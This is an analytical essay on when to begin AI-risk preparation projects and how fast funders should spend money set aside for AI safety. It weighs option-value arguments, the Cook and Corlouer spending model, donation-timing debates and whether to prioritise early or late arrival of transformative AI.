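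The argument about the date does not apply to other things a planner may be waiting to learn, such as which methods developers will use, which companies will lead or which countermeasures work. Some of those answers have come well before the arrival of transformative AI. A planner who had waited three years before funding work like MIRI's 2017 programme would have known more about its prospects, but not more about when AGI would arrive.

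Sarma and colleagues match the timing of each action to the relevant evidence. They would adjust safety and security measures as AI capabilities develop, and workforce policy once the labour market shows real effects. They would keep investing in innovation whatever the timeline. Waiting for evidence is sensible when the response is quick, but a project that takes three years can finish in time only if the evidence appears at least three years before transformative AI arrives. The evidence for retraining programmes might appear that early if AI displaces workers gradually, but not if displacement and transformative AI come in the same year.

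Economic models of long construction projects support this point about lead times. Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, found that greater uncertainty discourages investment when a project is quick to build, but encourages it over some range when the project is slow enough. A firm that waits for good news before starting a slow project will miss much of the benefit, because the news may be out of date by the time the project is ready. *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* reports a similar result for firms that also choose how large a factory to build. With a long lead time, uncertainty has much less effect on the plan, and for plausible numbers it leads the firm to build slightly earlier and smaller.

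Neither model is about AI, and both measure the cost of delay in lost profit. But a funder might reasonably start "earlier and smaller" on a slow project whose final form is unclear.

The prospect of better tools can also keep a planner waiting too long. *Investment Timing and Technological Breakthroughs* (Décamps, Gensbittel and Mariotti, 2021) models a firm that can invest in today's technology or wait for a better one, which will appear once market conditions are good enough. The firm doesn't know how good they must be. A possible breakthrough always raises the return the firm should demand from today's technology, sometimes without limit. The firm settles for today's technology only when conditions have worsened enough that a breakthrough looks distant.

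A safety researcher who keeps expecting better AI tools next year is in a similar position, and can rationally postpone the same project several times. But the researcher's opportunity, unlike the firm's, can expire. The advance that brings better tools may also bring arrival closer, so the hazard rate may be highest just when waiting looks most attractive.

### Buying the option cheaply

Planners can usually choose something between committing everything and doing nothing. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed a landowner learns more as time passes, regardless of what the landowner does. But in preparing for AI, much of what a planner needs to know is whether the work is feasible, and somebody has to try it to find out.

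*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models the choice facing a company that is considering adopting AI. The company can deploy a full system now, run a pilot, or wait. A full system earns money immediately but gains only part of the benefit of later improvements in AI. Waiting costs nothing, but the company learns nothing about its own work. A pilot earns nothing at first, but it makes the company more capable and lets it decide later whether to deploy.

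In this model, greater uncertainty about future AI raises the value of both piloting and waiting but doesn't change the value of deploying immediately. Faster expected progress can also make full deployment now less attractive than the alternatives, if the installed system would benefit little from it. Uncertainty alone is not a reason to run a pilot, because a pilot is better than waiting exactly when the expected value of the capability it builds exceeds its cost.

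The model by Tewari, who works for a venture capital firm, has only two periods and leaves out competition between companies. It also leaves out the risk that the second period comes too late, which is the main risk for AI preparation. Adding that risk makes pilots more valuable if they save time.

To see how much, return to the $100 million safety project, and suppose that its first year consists of design and recruitment costing $10 million. The planner can pay for that year alone, find out which methods developers are using, and then finish the project on its original schedule or abandon it. With a 10% chance of arrival during the year, the expected net benefits are:

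- $50 million for committing the full sum now
- $90 million for waiting a year
- $99.5 million for paying for the first year only

With a 40% chance of arrival, waiting is worth only $60 million, while the staged project is worth $113 million. The gap arises because staging loses no time. The staged project is worth more here than at 10% because the planner is more likely to avoid spending the remaining $90 million. Both figures hold the project's own value fixed, although a higher hazard rate would usually change that too.

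Business schools teach staged investment as an ordinary technique. *Real Options*, a primer from Columbia Business School, describes each stage of an investment as an option on the next, and notes that staging is common in industries that depend on research, such as pharmaceuticals. In AI preparation, an early stage might produce a tested design for a secure data centre, a draft bill that a legislature could take up quickly or a small team that has worked together on the problem. The team may be the most useful of these, since its members can move to another project if the first one turns out to be a mistake, while a design for the wrong building would have little value.

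The technique depends on two conditions that planners often neglect. One is that the first stage must shorten the later work. Tewari similarly argues that, for companies, advice to "start small" is incomplete unless the small start builds something that carries over to the full system. A discussion paper, for example, doesn't meet this condition if it leaves all the hiring and drafting for later.

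The planner must also be willing to stop a project. Tewari cites a warning from research on corporate strategy that a series of decisions is a real option only if losses are limited and the next step offers a meaningful choice. A research team with salaries and a reputation at stake will usually find reasons to continue. It helps to agree in advance on what would end the project, and planners can use similar agreements to decide when to expand it, as a later section on triggers explains.

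### What a better forecast is worth

Staging lets a planner learn about the project. A planner could instead pay for research into when AI will arrive, and use the starting rule to estimate what that research is worth. Suppose again that the hazard rate is either 3% or 10%, with equal probability. If B is 10C, a planner who doesn't know which rate is right should start now, for an expected net benefit of 1.91C. Knowing the rate would raise this to 1.96C, because the planner would wait if it were 3%. The planner should therefore pay at most about 5% of the project's cost for the research.

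Knowing the true rate is worth more when the project is weaker. If B is 5C, a planner with no further information does best to wait about four years, for an expected value of 0.50C. Knowing the true rate would raise that to 0.65C, so a perfect forecast is worth 15% of the project's cost. Real forecasts are imperfect, so they would be worth less.

The stakes are larger for a funder scheduling a whole budget. Cook (December 2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, estimated them by extending a spending model described in the next section. He compared two AGI forecasts, a short one with a median of 2027 and a medium one, taken from Metaculus, with a median of 2039. The funder assigns a probability to each forecast and follows the best spending schedule for the resulting mixture.

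Cook then supposed that the funder's probabilities change. He calculated how well the old schedule would do under the new probabilities and compared it with the best schedule for them. He measured both by the probability that AGI goes well, with a discount for later dates.

According to his summary, a funder who moves from near certainty in the medium forecast to near certainty in the short one gains 40% by switching schedules. A funder who moves the other way gains 20%. These are relative gains, so a 40% improvement would turn a 10% chance of success into 14%.

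The figures vary with the model. When Cook assumed that making AGI safe is of medium difficulty, complete reversals of belief produced gains of 20% and 35% in his model of money, and 18% and 45% in his model of a community's capacity to do useful work. He is also inconsistent about who gains most. In his summary, the larger gain goes to people who had been sure of medium timelines, but in his discussion of the results, the greatest gains go to people who are wrongly confident in short ones. It would be unwise to rely on either ordering, though in both, people who are very sure and wrong gain a lot from changing their minds.

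In Cook's results, a shift in belief of less than 10 percentage points brings little or no gain, and even a move from 40% to 60% brings very little. His figures for the mixtures help to explain why. A funder who gives the short forecast a 25% chance has a median arrival date of 2033, compared with 2028 for one who gives it 75%. Both face a substantial risk that transformative AI arrives early and a substantial chance that it is decades away, so both need a schedule that works in either case.

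Small changes in belief also tend to matter little because a schedule close to the best one does almost as well. If the loss grew with the square of the error, and adjusting to a complete reversal of belief were worth 40%, adjusting to a 10-point change would be worth only 0.4%. Cook's model of money is a partial exception, since in places a small increase in the probability of short timelines shifts the best schedule strongly towards early spending.

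Cook warned that his parameters were guesses, and he was less confident in these results than in his earlier ones about spending. He expected a more robust version of the model to show smaller gains in the same direction. He also believed that the AI safety community was spending much less than even the medium forecast justified. If so, someone deciding whether to spend more in 2022 could have chosen correctly without settling when transformative AI would arrive.

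### Do timeline updates change decisions?

*Enough about AI timelines* (Elmore, 2025) makes the practical version of this argument. Holly Elmore leads PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause on developing the most advanced AI. She wrote in April 2025 that people had known for at least two years that the risk of catastrophe was too high and too close. She argued that a strong plan should survive most changes in the forecast, and that if every new estimate forces a change of plan, the plan was too fragile to begin with.

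Elmore accepts that a careful forecast can be useful for public outreach or career planning, but she objects to the constant attention to small updates. She has seen people abandon projects that might have peaked in 2029, then spend months looking for faster but worse ones. They treated the median forecast date as a cutoff, although their original projects would have done some good before it and could have done more if AI arrived later.

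A commenter called tlevin agreed that people plan too much around a single median, but listed five decisions that do depend on the date:

- which political party to work with, since the current US administration may or may not be in office when it matters
- whether to spend effort on public statements that officials might have forgotten by then
- whether to go to graduate school
- when philanthropists should spend their money
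- whether to do technical research on today's models, which may not resemble the ones that transform the world

Another commenter, calebp, thought timelines matter even to a campaign for a pause, because its organisers must decide how fast to use up their money and people, and what to prepare before a frightening incident draws public attention.

Much of this disagreement is about how much a forecast has to change before people should change their plans. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, thought it was useful to distinguish between timelines of two years, five years, twenty years and much longer, but that more precision was often not worthwhile. Benjamin Todd agreed that nobody should revise plans from month to month, but he thought timelines had shortened enough between 2022 and 2024 for many people to reconsider what they were doing.

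The starting rule and Cook's results both support this middle position. Elmore is right about strong projects and small updates, because a project worth ten times its cost should begin now across a wide range of beliefs about when transformative AI will arrive. But her argument is weaker for marginal projects and for any project whose lead time is close to the expected wait. Some updates are also large. The AI Futures Project's highest estimate from November 2026 was a 65% chance of AI able to do all white-collar work before 2028. Anyone who accepts that estimate should reconsider a three-year project, because it would probably finish too late.

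A more specific dispute is whether political campaigns for an AI pause should wait. Another commenter on Elmore's post raised the researcher Carl Shulman's argument that pushing for a pause too early might spoil the chance of getting one when AI is improving fastest and a pause would matter most. Elmore called this kind of timing "too galaxy-brained". She thinks campaigning builds political influence instead of using it up, and that an alarming incident will help the cause mainly if people have already heard of a pause.

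Another participant supported her by citing a finding that US presidents' successes in Congress tend to lead to further successes. But that finding is about politicians who win, and a campaign for a pause may lose for years before it wins anything. Berger suspects that an early California bill created lasting opponents, which is some evidence for Shulman's side. Drafting a pause agreement and explaining it to officials would be less likely to create such opponents than forcing an early vote, and would still save time if support grew suddenly.

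## How fast should money set aside for AI risk be spent?

The starting rule in the last section is for deciding when to begin a single project. A funder with an endowment must also decide how much of its capital to spend each year and how much to invest for later.

### The case for saving

At a return of 5% a year after inflation, $1 million grows to $4.3 million in 30 years, so waiting can leave much more to spend. Altruists also have less reason than most people to prefer benefits sooner. Someone who cares about people in 2056 as much as people today has a low discount rate, which means they count later benefits at almost full value.

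*Giving now vs. later for existential risk* (Dickens, 2020) compares several simple models and finds no strong overall case for either side. Giving later does better in the simplest model, where nobody else works on the problem and the movement doesn't grow. Faster growth of the movement, or more spending by outsiders, strengthens the case for giving now. If spending reduces the risk only temporarily, the funder should spend part of the budget in every period.

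None of this includes a deadline. Dickens (2026) added one in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* to decide how fast to spend his own charitable fund. He assumes his money stops mattering once AI transforms the world. If he knew the date, he would give the same amount every year until then, because early gifts can have compounding effects and late gifts benefit from better information.

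With five years left until transformative AI, he would give 20% of his starting wealth each year, and with ten years left, 10%. If the two dates are equally likely, he puts half the money into each plan, which means giving 15% in each of the first five years and 5% in each of the next five. For a full timeline distribution, he divides each arrival date's probability by the number of years from the start until that date. The share he gives in any year is the sum of these figures for all later arrival dates.

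Under one method, a donor whose median estimate of the wait for transformative AI is seven years should start by giving around 20% of their starting wealth a year. That is more than the 14% they would give if they were certain of seven years, because the shortest possible waits call for very large gifts. The advice is to recalculate before each donation. The method leaves out investment returns and starts by assuming that the money is given evenly over the wait, so it can't show whether saving is worthwhile.

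### How Cook and Corlouer's model works

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) combines returns, depreciation and arrival dates in one model. In it, a single funder controls all the money set aside for AI risk and uses it to buy research and influence. Research means whatever would make AGI go well if the funder had complete control over it, such as technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe models. Influence is the degree of control over how AGI is developed, whether through personal contacts or laws.

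Three equations describe how money (M), research (R) and influence (I) change each year. With the best guesses filled in, and spending in millions of dollars a year, they are:

M′ = r·M − x_R − x_I

R′ = x_R^0.3 − 0.03·R

I′ = c·x_I^0.2·I^0.3 − 0.25·I

In the first, capital grows at the rate r and shrinks by what the funder spends on research (x_R) and influence (x_I). r starts at 20% a year and falls towards 8.5%, roughly the historical return on US shares.

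The exponent of 0.3 in the second equation makes returns to research spending diminish steeply. Doubling a year's spending adds only 23% to that year's new research, and spending ten times as much only doubles the new research. Returns to influence diminish even faster, although influence already gained makes further influence cheaper. The factor c falls as more people compete for developers' attention. Cook set it at 1 for 2015, 0.9 for 2017 and 0.6 for 2022, and expected it to end at 0.02, which would make influence 50 times as expensive as in 2015.

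The next step combines research and influence into preparedness, S:

S = (γ·R^ρ + (1−γ)·I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here γ is the weight on research, and ρ measures how well research and influence can replace each other. At ρ = 1 they are perfect substitutes. At very low values, preparedness depends almost entirely on whichever is scarcer. Cook and Corlouer chose 0.3 because they think the problem is mainly technical but that nobody can solve it without influencing developers.

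Preparedness then determines Q, the probability that AGI goes well if it arrives at that moment:

Q = 1/(1 + e^(−l(S−S₀)))

This curve is S-shaped. It is nearly flat when preparedness is low, steep around S₀, where the chance of success is 50%, and nearly flat again when success is almost certain. A higher l makes the middle steeper.

The last equation averages success over all arrival dates:

U = ∫ Q(t)·p(t)·e^(−kt) dt

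Here p(t) is the timeline distribution, and k is a discount rate of 2% a year, mainly to account for the risk of other catastrophes that would make the work irrelevant. A computer searches for the spending path that maximizes U, although it may miss the best one.

### How fast preparations lose value

The 0.03 and 0.25 in the equations are estimates of depreciation. A second model from the same source divides activities into those that build capacity and those that use it up, and adds an estimate for direct work, such as putting safety features into current systems.

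| Preparation | Loss a year | Time to lose half its value | 90% range for the yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 3% | 23 years | 1% to 20% |
| Influence | 25% | 2.8 years | 15% to 300% |
| Direct work on current systems | 50% | 1.4 years | None given |

These are continuous rates, so a 300% loss means influence halves in value about every three months. Influence fades when the developers a funder knows fall behind or new developers appear.

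Cook guessed that between 1% and 30% of research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if AGI came only in 2050. That is a loss of about 4% to 16% a year over those 28 years. For research as a whole, he used a lower rate of 3% a year. The starting rule in the previous section assumed 10%. The two research programmes from 2017 show how widely real cases can differ.

### Two schedules worked by hand

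Cook and Corlouer also give a simpler version that leaves out influence, depreciation and discounting and can be solved with a calculator. The funder starts with $4 billion, unspent money grows at 10% a year, and each year's new research again equals that year's spending raised to the power of 0.3.

The slower of two hypothetical funders spends 3% of its capital a year, so its capital and spending both grow at 7%. It starts by spending $120 million a year, which buys 120^0.3, or 4.2, units of research. Its annual research output grows at 0.3 × 7%, or 2.1%, so its total research after t years is 4.2·(e^(0.021t) − 1)/0.021.

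The fast funder spends 20% of its capital a year, so its capital and spending shrink by 10% a year. It starts by spending $800 million a year, which buys 7.4 units a year. After t years, it has bought a total of 7.4·(1 − e^(−0.03t))/0.03 units.

If AGI would have a 4% chance of going well if it arrived today, and l is 0.05, the success curve reaches 50% after about 64 more units of research.

| AGI arrives after | Research, slow funder | Research, fast funder | Success, slow funder | Success, fast funder |
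|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 22 | 34 | 11% | 19% |
| 10 years | 47 | 64 | 30% | 51% |
| 20 years | 105 | 112 | 89% | 92% |
| 30 years | 176 | 147 | 99.6% | 98% |

If the four dates are equally likely, the slow funder has a 57% chance of success and the fast one 65%, a relative gain of 13%. By year 20 the slow funder has $16 billion left and the fast one about $0.5 billion, but the slow funder doesn't catch up in total research until year 23. Any money still unspent when AGI arrives has no value in the model.

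### When a harder problem favours saving

If the problem were much harder, so that AGI arriving today had only a 0.1% chance of going well, and everything else stayed the same, it would take 138 units of research instead of 64 to reach a 50% chance of success. The slow funder would then do better, with a 26% chance of success against 21% for the fast funder.

The S-shape causes the reversal. If AGI arrives within ten years, neither funder has more than about a 2% chance of success, so the fast funder's early lead makes almost no difference. Most of the remaining chance of success comes from arrival after 30 years, when the slow funder has an 87% chance and the fast one 61%. A funder at the flat bottom of the curve can reasonably save for arrival dates by which it could reach the steep part.

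Cook and Corlouer found a similar case in the full model, with a median arrival date of 2030. It required a 0.1% starting chance of success, a discount rate of only 0.5%, and research that could largely replace influence. They regard such cases as exceptions. Saving for late arrival makes sense only if a few decades of work can reach the steep part and influence either matters little or doesn't become much more expensive in the meantime. If no amount of spending this century would get the funder off the flat part, steady spending is better.

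The size of the endowment has a similar effect. With ten times the money, the funder spends at a much higher rate because the steep part of the curve is close, and U rises from 0.32 to 0.67. With a tenth of the money, U falls to 0.09 and the funder does better to save first.

Spending heavily at once can be right even when arrival looks distant. In Cook and Corlouer's example, the median arrival date is 2050, research is a poor substitute for influence, and influence either fades quickly or is quickly becoming more expensive. Influence is then cheapest to buy now. *We need unhobbled donors* applies this argument to American politics, claiming that a dollar in 2026 can buy things that a dollar in 2028 can't. By the time later money arrives, candidates and the administration may have settled their positions on AI. That loss would be hard to quantify, but Cook's guesses imply that a dollar bought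 about 8% less influence each year between 2017 and 2022.

### The recommended rates

In the full model, the best spending rate for 2022 to 2030 was usually between 5% and 35% of capital a year. Cook and Corlouer estimated that the community was then spending at most 3%. The table gives the best schedule's approximate average rate for that period, followed by how much better that schedule does than spending 2% a year on research and 2% on influence forever. "Easy", "medium" and "hard" mean a 25%, 10% and 4% chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022, with a flatter success curve for the harder cases.

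| Difficulty | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% a year, gain 37.6% | 18% a year, gain 18.4% | 15% a year, gain 11.8% |
| Medium | 30% a year, gain 39.3% | 12% a year, gain 14.9% | 10% a year, gain 12.0% |
| Hard | 35% a year, gain 12.3% | 6–8% a year, gain 5.85% | 5–9% a year, gain 1.55% |

The bottom row gives ranges because the figures in the paper's text are inconsistent. The text also gives a gain of around 30% for the middle case, twice the figure in the paper's own table, so all of these numbers are best read as rough estimates.

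Earlier arrival of transformative AI raises the best spending rate at every level of difficulty. A harder problem raises the rate if the median arrival date is 2030, but lowers it if the median is later. About half the money goes to research and half to influence, though the share for influence falls after 2030 as influence becomes more expensive.

The best spending schedule is generally 5 to 15% better than spending only investment returns and keeping capital constant.

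Cook later replaced most of the single guesses with ranges and looked for schedules that did well across random draws from them. The best constant rate was only 4 to 6% a year. If the funder could change rates once, in 2030, the best plan was about 8% before and 6% after. These runs used few samples. Still, 4% is at the edge of this range, although in the main results the best schedule beat the 4% schedule by up to 39%. The case that funders were spending too little in 2022 is therefore much firmer than the case for spending 20 or 30% a year.

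In the model, a fire alarm is a period of certain warning before AGI arrives. It raises U by 36% if funders can spend 10% of their money over a final six months, and by 56% if they can spend 20% over a final year. These gains assume that everyone involved knows exactly when AGI will arrive.

The 36% and 56% figures also depend on an arbitrary choice of unit for money. A reader who checked the equations pointed out that this choice changes the value of spending after the alarm relative to spending before it. Research grows with spending to the power of 0.3 before the alarm and 0.05 after it, so switching from millions of dollars to single dollars would multiply research before the alarm by 63 and research after it by only 2. Cook replied that the main results are unaffected because they assume no alarm. The two figures are not among those results, so the only safe conclusion from them is that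 money available at the last minute could be worth having.

It is also unclear whether the possibility of a future warning should change spending today. In the main model, that possibility raises the best spending rate before the warning comes, which surprised Cook and Corlouer. In the later runs, by contrast, Cook expected that removing the warning would raise the rate.

### How much rests on the assumptions

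The model has around 40 inputs. Cook chose the values himself and says he spent "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". He and Corlouer published the model as a tool and urged readers to enter their own numbers.

Assuming a single funder leaves out what other people will do with their money. The same reader argued that someone who controls only part of the money is playing a game against other funders, and so needs a different kind of model, such as Philip Trammell's model of patient and impatient funders. Cook thought a single large funder was close enough to reality because the people funding this work shared a goal.

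Cook and Corlouer consider the omission of outside research their model's biggest weakness, especially for long timelines. The omission is harmless if universities and developers do little useful safety work, and if they do a lot, the funder's schedule hardly matters anyway. Outside work would matter most between these two cases, where a funder could save money by leaving some problems to others.

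The model also makes the simplifying assumption that returns are constant. In 2022 funders were short of staff to vet grants and of large projects worth backing, so a sudden jump to spending 30% a year would probably have achieved less than the model predicts. One reader suspected that funders were already supporting everything that looked worthwhile, and that much higher spending might do harm by giving the movement a reputation for extravagance. But early grants can build the organisations that later use money well. Returns would then diminish less steeply in later years, and small early grants would be worth more than the model allows.

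Returns can also improve without the funder's help. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* notes that stronger AI can make later safety research more productive, and that knowledge gained later has less time to go out of date. Both favour waiting, but waiting leaves earlier dangers unaddressed.

In the model, spending does not affect when AGI arrives. A funder who could delay AGI by supporting new laws would have another reason to buy influence early. Cook and Corlouer think the effect would be small if AGI is near but could matter if it arrives later. Spending could also bring AGI sooner, since some critics of early RLHF research think safety money sped up AI development.

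### Peak spending after the likeliest date

In the second model, the funder holds a stock of capacity that includes money, skills, people and trust. Capacity grows by 40% a year at first and eventually by 20%. Using capacity produces direct work, which helps immediately but loses half its value in 1.4 years. The funder should use 5 to 10% of its capacity a year if the median arrival date is 2030, and no more than about 3% a year for now if the median is later.

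In every case, the heaviest spending begins after the most likely arrival date. One reader found this "super counterintuitive" and asked whether it was a reason to reject the model.

The result follows from the assumptions. The most likely year usually has only a small share of the total probability, and the years after it are almost as likely. If capacity grows by 25% a year while the probability of arrival falls by 5% a year, a funder who waits another year will have far more capacity for a date that is nearly as likely.

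But this depends on growth that few movements could sustain, and on a timeline distribution that starts at zero and gives the first few years very little probability. Cook and Corlouer say that more weight on those years would inevitably raise the initial rate. So the objection applies more to the inputs than to the idea of peaking late. A funder who gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving within five years, as Ord does, shouldn't copy this schedule.

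### Which inputs from 2022 are out of date

- **Arrival dates.** The 2040 median came from Metaculus and was 18 years away. Ord's current median is 12 years away, and the AI Futures Project's dates are much closer. Sarma and colleagues find that several independent methods show forecasts moving earlier, and that the gap between optimistic and pessimistic ones has narrowed. This favours faster spending. Since the 2030 median was 8 years away in 2022, Ord's forecast falls between the first two columns of the table of rates.
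- **Starting money.** The estimate of $4 billion assumed that 15% of the effective altruism movement's $32.3 billion would go to AI. More than half of that larger sum was Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune, which disappeared in the collapse of FTX a few weeks later. A smaller endowment means slower spending in the model, though the new money now arriving pushes the other way.
- **Growth of capital.** The initial 20% a year was based on growth from 2015 to 2022 that included the same fortune. Without it, the figure would have been about 6%. In the model, slower growth lowers the best rate, although it stays above what the community was spending.
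- **Current spending.** The 3% ceiling is also obsolete. Coefficient Giving made most of its largest-ever grants for catastrophic risks, those over $20 million, this year. Its biggest for AI safety is $160 million for Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. In 2021 it spent $80 million on AI risk, out of roughly $3 billion that could be assumed to be for that purpose. The $1 billion it expects to commit in 2026 would be about a third of that sum, though its resources have probably changed too. Higher spending doesn't alter the best rate, but it does shrink the gap that Cook and Corlouer wanted funders to close.

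### What transformative AI does to the return on savings

An endowment could grow unusually fast because transformative AI is coming, but all these models treat the return on savings as independent of AI's arrival.

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which AI eventually replaces human workers and richer households control more of the AI labour. Each household saves more to secure a larger share. Since they all do this, none ends up with one, but interest rates rise because lenders want compensation for giving up assets that would bring them some of that labour.

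If control of AI labour is proportional to wealth, one-year interest rates start at about 10% or 16%, depending on which of two arrival forecasts households believe. Without competition for AI labour, they would be about 3%. Thirty-year rates rise to just over 12% under both forecasts, from 7.2% and 5.7%. The return on physical capital falls because households save so much that capital becomes abundant.

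Households in the model also save about 80% of output at first, which Maresca calls extreme. The model assumes that all households have the same wealth and beliefs about AI, and that productivity grows 30% a year after transformative AI arrives. The model is better evidence that expectations can raise returns than that a funder will earn 16%.

A simplified calculation shows how much higher returns should slow spending. Suppose the hazard rate (h) is constant, research has the diminishing returns described above, and each unit of research adds equally to the chance of success, so there is no S-curve. If money is worthless after arrival, the best share of capital to spend each year is:

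(h − 0.3r)/0.7

At a hazard rate of 10%, the share is 13% if returns are 3%, 10% if returns are 10%, and 7% if returns are 16%. Steady depreciation of the research doesn't change these shares, because it reduces the value of early and late spending by the same proportion.

Some donors hope for much higher returns than the 5% a year after inflation that Dickens assumes. A commenter on Dickens's 2026 model thought 50 to 100% a year was reasonable for funds that bet on AI, based on those funds' past returns. Dickens replied that other investors can see those returns too, and that shares that did best over three to five years have tended to do worse than the market afterwards.

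Suppose the optimist is right for three years, after which returns drop to 10%. At the same hazard rate, the best share to spend this year falls from 10% to about 6% if returns in those three years are 50%, and to 3.5% if they are 100%. Even very high returns would not justify stopping spending altogether, because the first dollars spent each year do the most good.

In this calculation, higher returns slow spending, while in Cook and Corlouer's results faster growth raises the best spending rate. The S-curve probably explains the difference, since faster growth makes the funder richer and lets it reach the steep part of the curve. A funder therefore needs some view of how hard the problem is to know whether a higher return should speed up or slow its spending.

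The case for saving is stronger if money is still useful after AGI arrives. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson discuss early research on this possibility. They suggest that a philanthropist who takes transformative AI seriously should expect investments to grow perhaps 10 to 100 times, because markets don't seem to have priced it in. They also reject AGI as a deadline for spending, and think most philanthropic money should be spent during the intelligence explosion, when AI is rapidly improving AI, instead of before it.

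The recommended rates change considerably if money left over after AGI counts as valuable. In a simple model that values leftover money by its logarithm, so that each doubling is worth the same, the best spending rate peaks at about 3% a year if the median forecast for AGI is 2050. Even if the median is only ten years away, it is 5%.

Carol N (2026), in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, reports that in a draft by MacAskill, a large donor gives away about 5% of its current budget by the end of 2029. She thinks 30 to 50% would be better. Spread over the period, the draft's figure is roughly 1.5% a year and hers is 9 to 15%. Only her range overlaps with the recommended rates from the models above for a hazard rate of 10%.

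She accepts that AI investments could do very well, but objects that the donors who will give later already hold them, so a saver's money wouldn't grow faster than theirs. She also doubts that money can do as much once humans have lost much of their influence to AI. New organisations also need years to find out what works and earn trust, and a sudden, large increase in grants in 2030 couldn't replace that time.

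The two sides disagree less about that last kind of spending. MacAskill also thinks some of the best grants today would let donors give more, faster and more effectively during the intelligence explosion. A donor can follow that advice and keep most of an endowment invested, but must pay for the staff and organisations before they are needed.

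## Should effort be aimed at early arrival or at late arrival?

A planner who has decided how much to spend this year still has to decide which arrival dates to plan for. A procedure for controlling next year's AI models is most useful if transformative AI arrives soon, while a summer school for teenagers helps only if it arrives much later.

### Probability times leverage

*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a Forethought research note by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, sets out a way to compare possible arrival dates. For each date, the planner multiplies the probability that transformative AI arrives then by what MacAskill and Taylor call leverage, the good a unit of effort would do in that case.

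Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI arrives within five years and an 80% chance that it arrives later. A year of one researcher's work preparing for early arrival would lower the risk of catastrophe by five in a million if AI arrives early, and a year preparing for late arrival would lower it by one in a million if AI arrives late. The expected reduction is then 0.2 × 5 = 1 in a million for early preparation and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 in a million for late preparation. The researcher should prepare for early arrival, although it is only a quarter as likely. The two options would be equal if the reduction were four times as large for early arrival, instead of five.

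These scores show where the next year of work should go, but a funder with a large budget also has to allow for diminishing returns. If the leverage figures hold when both dates receive equal effort, and each doubling of effort on a date adds the same benefit, the best split is proportional to the scores, with 56% of the budget for early arrival and 44% for late arrival. With the steeper returns to research that Cook and Corlouer assumed, the split is 58% to 42%. Both splits are strong hedges because they give early arrival almost three times the share that its probability alone would justify.

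### The case for early arrival

In a reply to Ord's essay for Forethought, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that most people should still focus on early arrival. He accepted that the range of possible dates is wide, but thought work aimed at the early ones has more leverage, because few people are working on the problem now and because it is easier to design measures for companies and methods that already exist. People may also think more practically about a close danger. He expects the risk to be higher if AI arrives early, and thinks most work achieves more when the risk is high.

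MacAskill and Taylor agree with much of this. They expect that if AI can do all AI research by the end of 2027, the US government will not have invested heavily in safety research and no binding international agreement on transformative AI will exist. With more time, governments and philanthropists would probably do much more, and the outcome would depend less on today's specialists.

However, extra effort does not always make a large difference when risk is high. In Cook and Corlouer's S-shaped curve, extra research does little when success is very unlikely. Another reply on the EA Forum argued that researchers are less likely to prevent misaligned AI in time if AI arrives early, so more people should work on delaying AI instead. The same commenter doubted that specialists are hedging well against early arrival, even if many of them expect it.

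Greenblatt and Ord disagree partly about probability. Greenblatt gives perhaps a 25% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and 50% within five. At 25%, preparing for early arrival deserves more effort only if that effort has more than three times the leverage of preparing for late arrival. At 50%, any advantage in leverage is enough. Ord gives a 20% chance within five years, which raises the threshold to more than four times, though he is forecasting a more demanding milestone.

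### When the important decisions come

tlevin (2026), in *Timelines to what?*, argues that planners should ask when people will make the most important decisions about AI, instead of when AI will reach some level of ability. Many of those decisions will come after the milestone. In a conversation with tlevin, Greenblatt endorsed placing only about 15% of the total importance before 2029, even though he expects full automation of AI research quite soon. tlevin then multiplies each period's share by an estimate of leverage:

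| Period | Share of decision importance | Leverage | Product | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 0.45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 0.25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 0.20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 0.13 | 13% |

Weighting by leverage gives the largest share to the period that had the smallest. But the leverage figures come from a 2024 internal survey at Coefficient Giving that asked a slightly different question, and tlevin says they could be totally wrong. If the figures were 1.5 and 2/3 instead of 3 and 1/3, every period would get between 21% and 28%. The result depends on leverage at least as much as on dates, and there is much less evidence about leverage.

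tlevin applies the method to a two-year master's degree in public policy starting in January 2027. The degree would make the student 40% more effective each year until the end of 2036, and have no effect after that. If she plans around a median arrival date at the end of 2033, the choice is a tie, since seven years of ordinary work equal five years at 1.4 times the effect.

Judged by the shares of decision importance, the degree is worth taking. She would miss the 15% that falls before 2029 but be 40% more effective during the 45% that falls in the following eight years, a gain of 18 points. If work before 2029 had three times the leverage, she would lose 45 points, and the degree would have to double her effectiveness to make up for it. With a 40% gain in effectiveness, the degree stops being worthwhile once work before 2029 has more than 1.2 times the leverage of work in the following eight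 years.

### The case for slower projects

Ord thinks governments hedge too little against early arrival, while specialists may be betting on it. He fears that some ministers will hear that the date is uncertain and choose whichever credible date suits them. He compares them to a mayor who learns that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

He is unsure about the specialists because it is hard to see everything the field is doing. tlevin is also unsure, and suspects that the field's current allocation may not be far from the weighted shares in the table. Neither has a count of who is working on what, which would be the most direct way to settle this part of the dispute.

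Ord argues for slower projects on the grounds that some grow for years. In 2009 he and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income to effective charities. More than 10,000 people have since joined, and he thinks this has done thousands of times as much good as his own donations would have. New research fields can grow in a similar way. But he chose these examples knowing that they had succeeded, and many new organisations never grow much.

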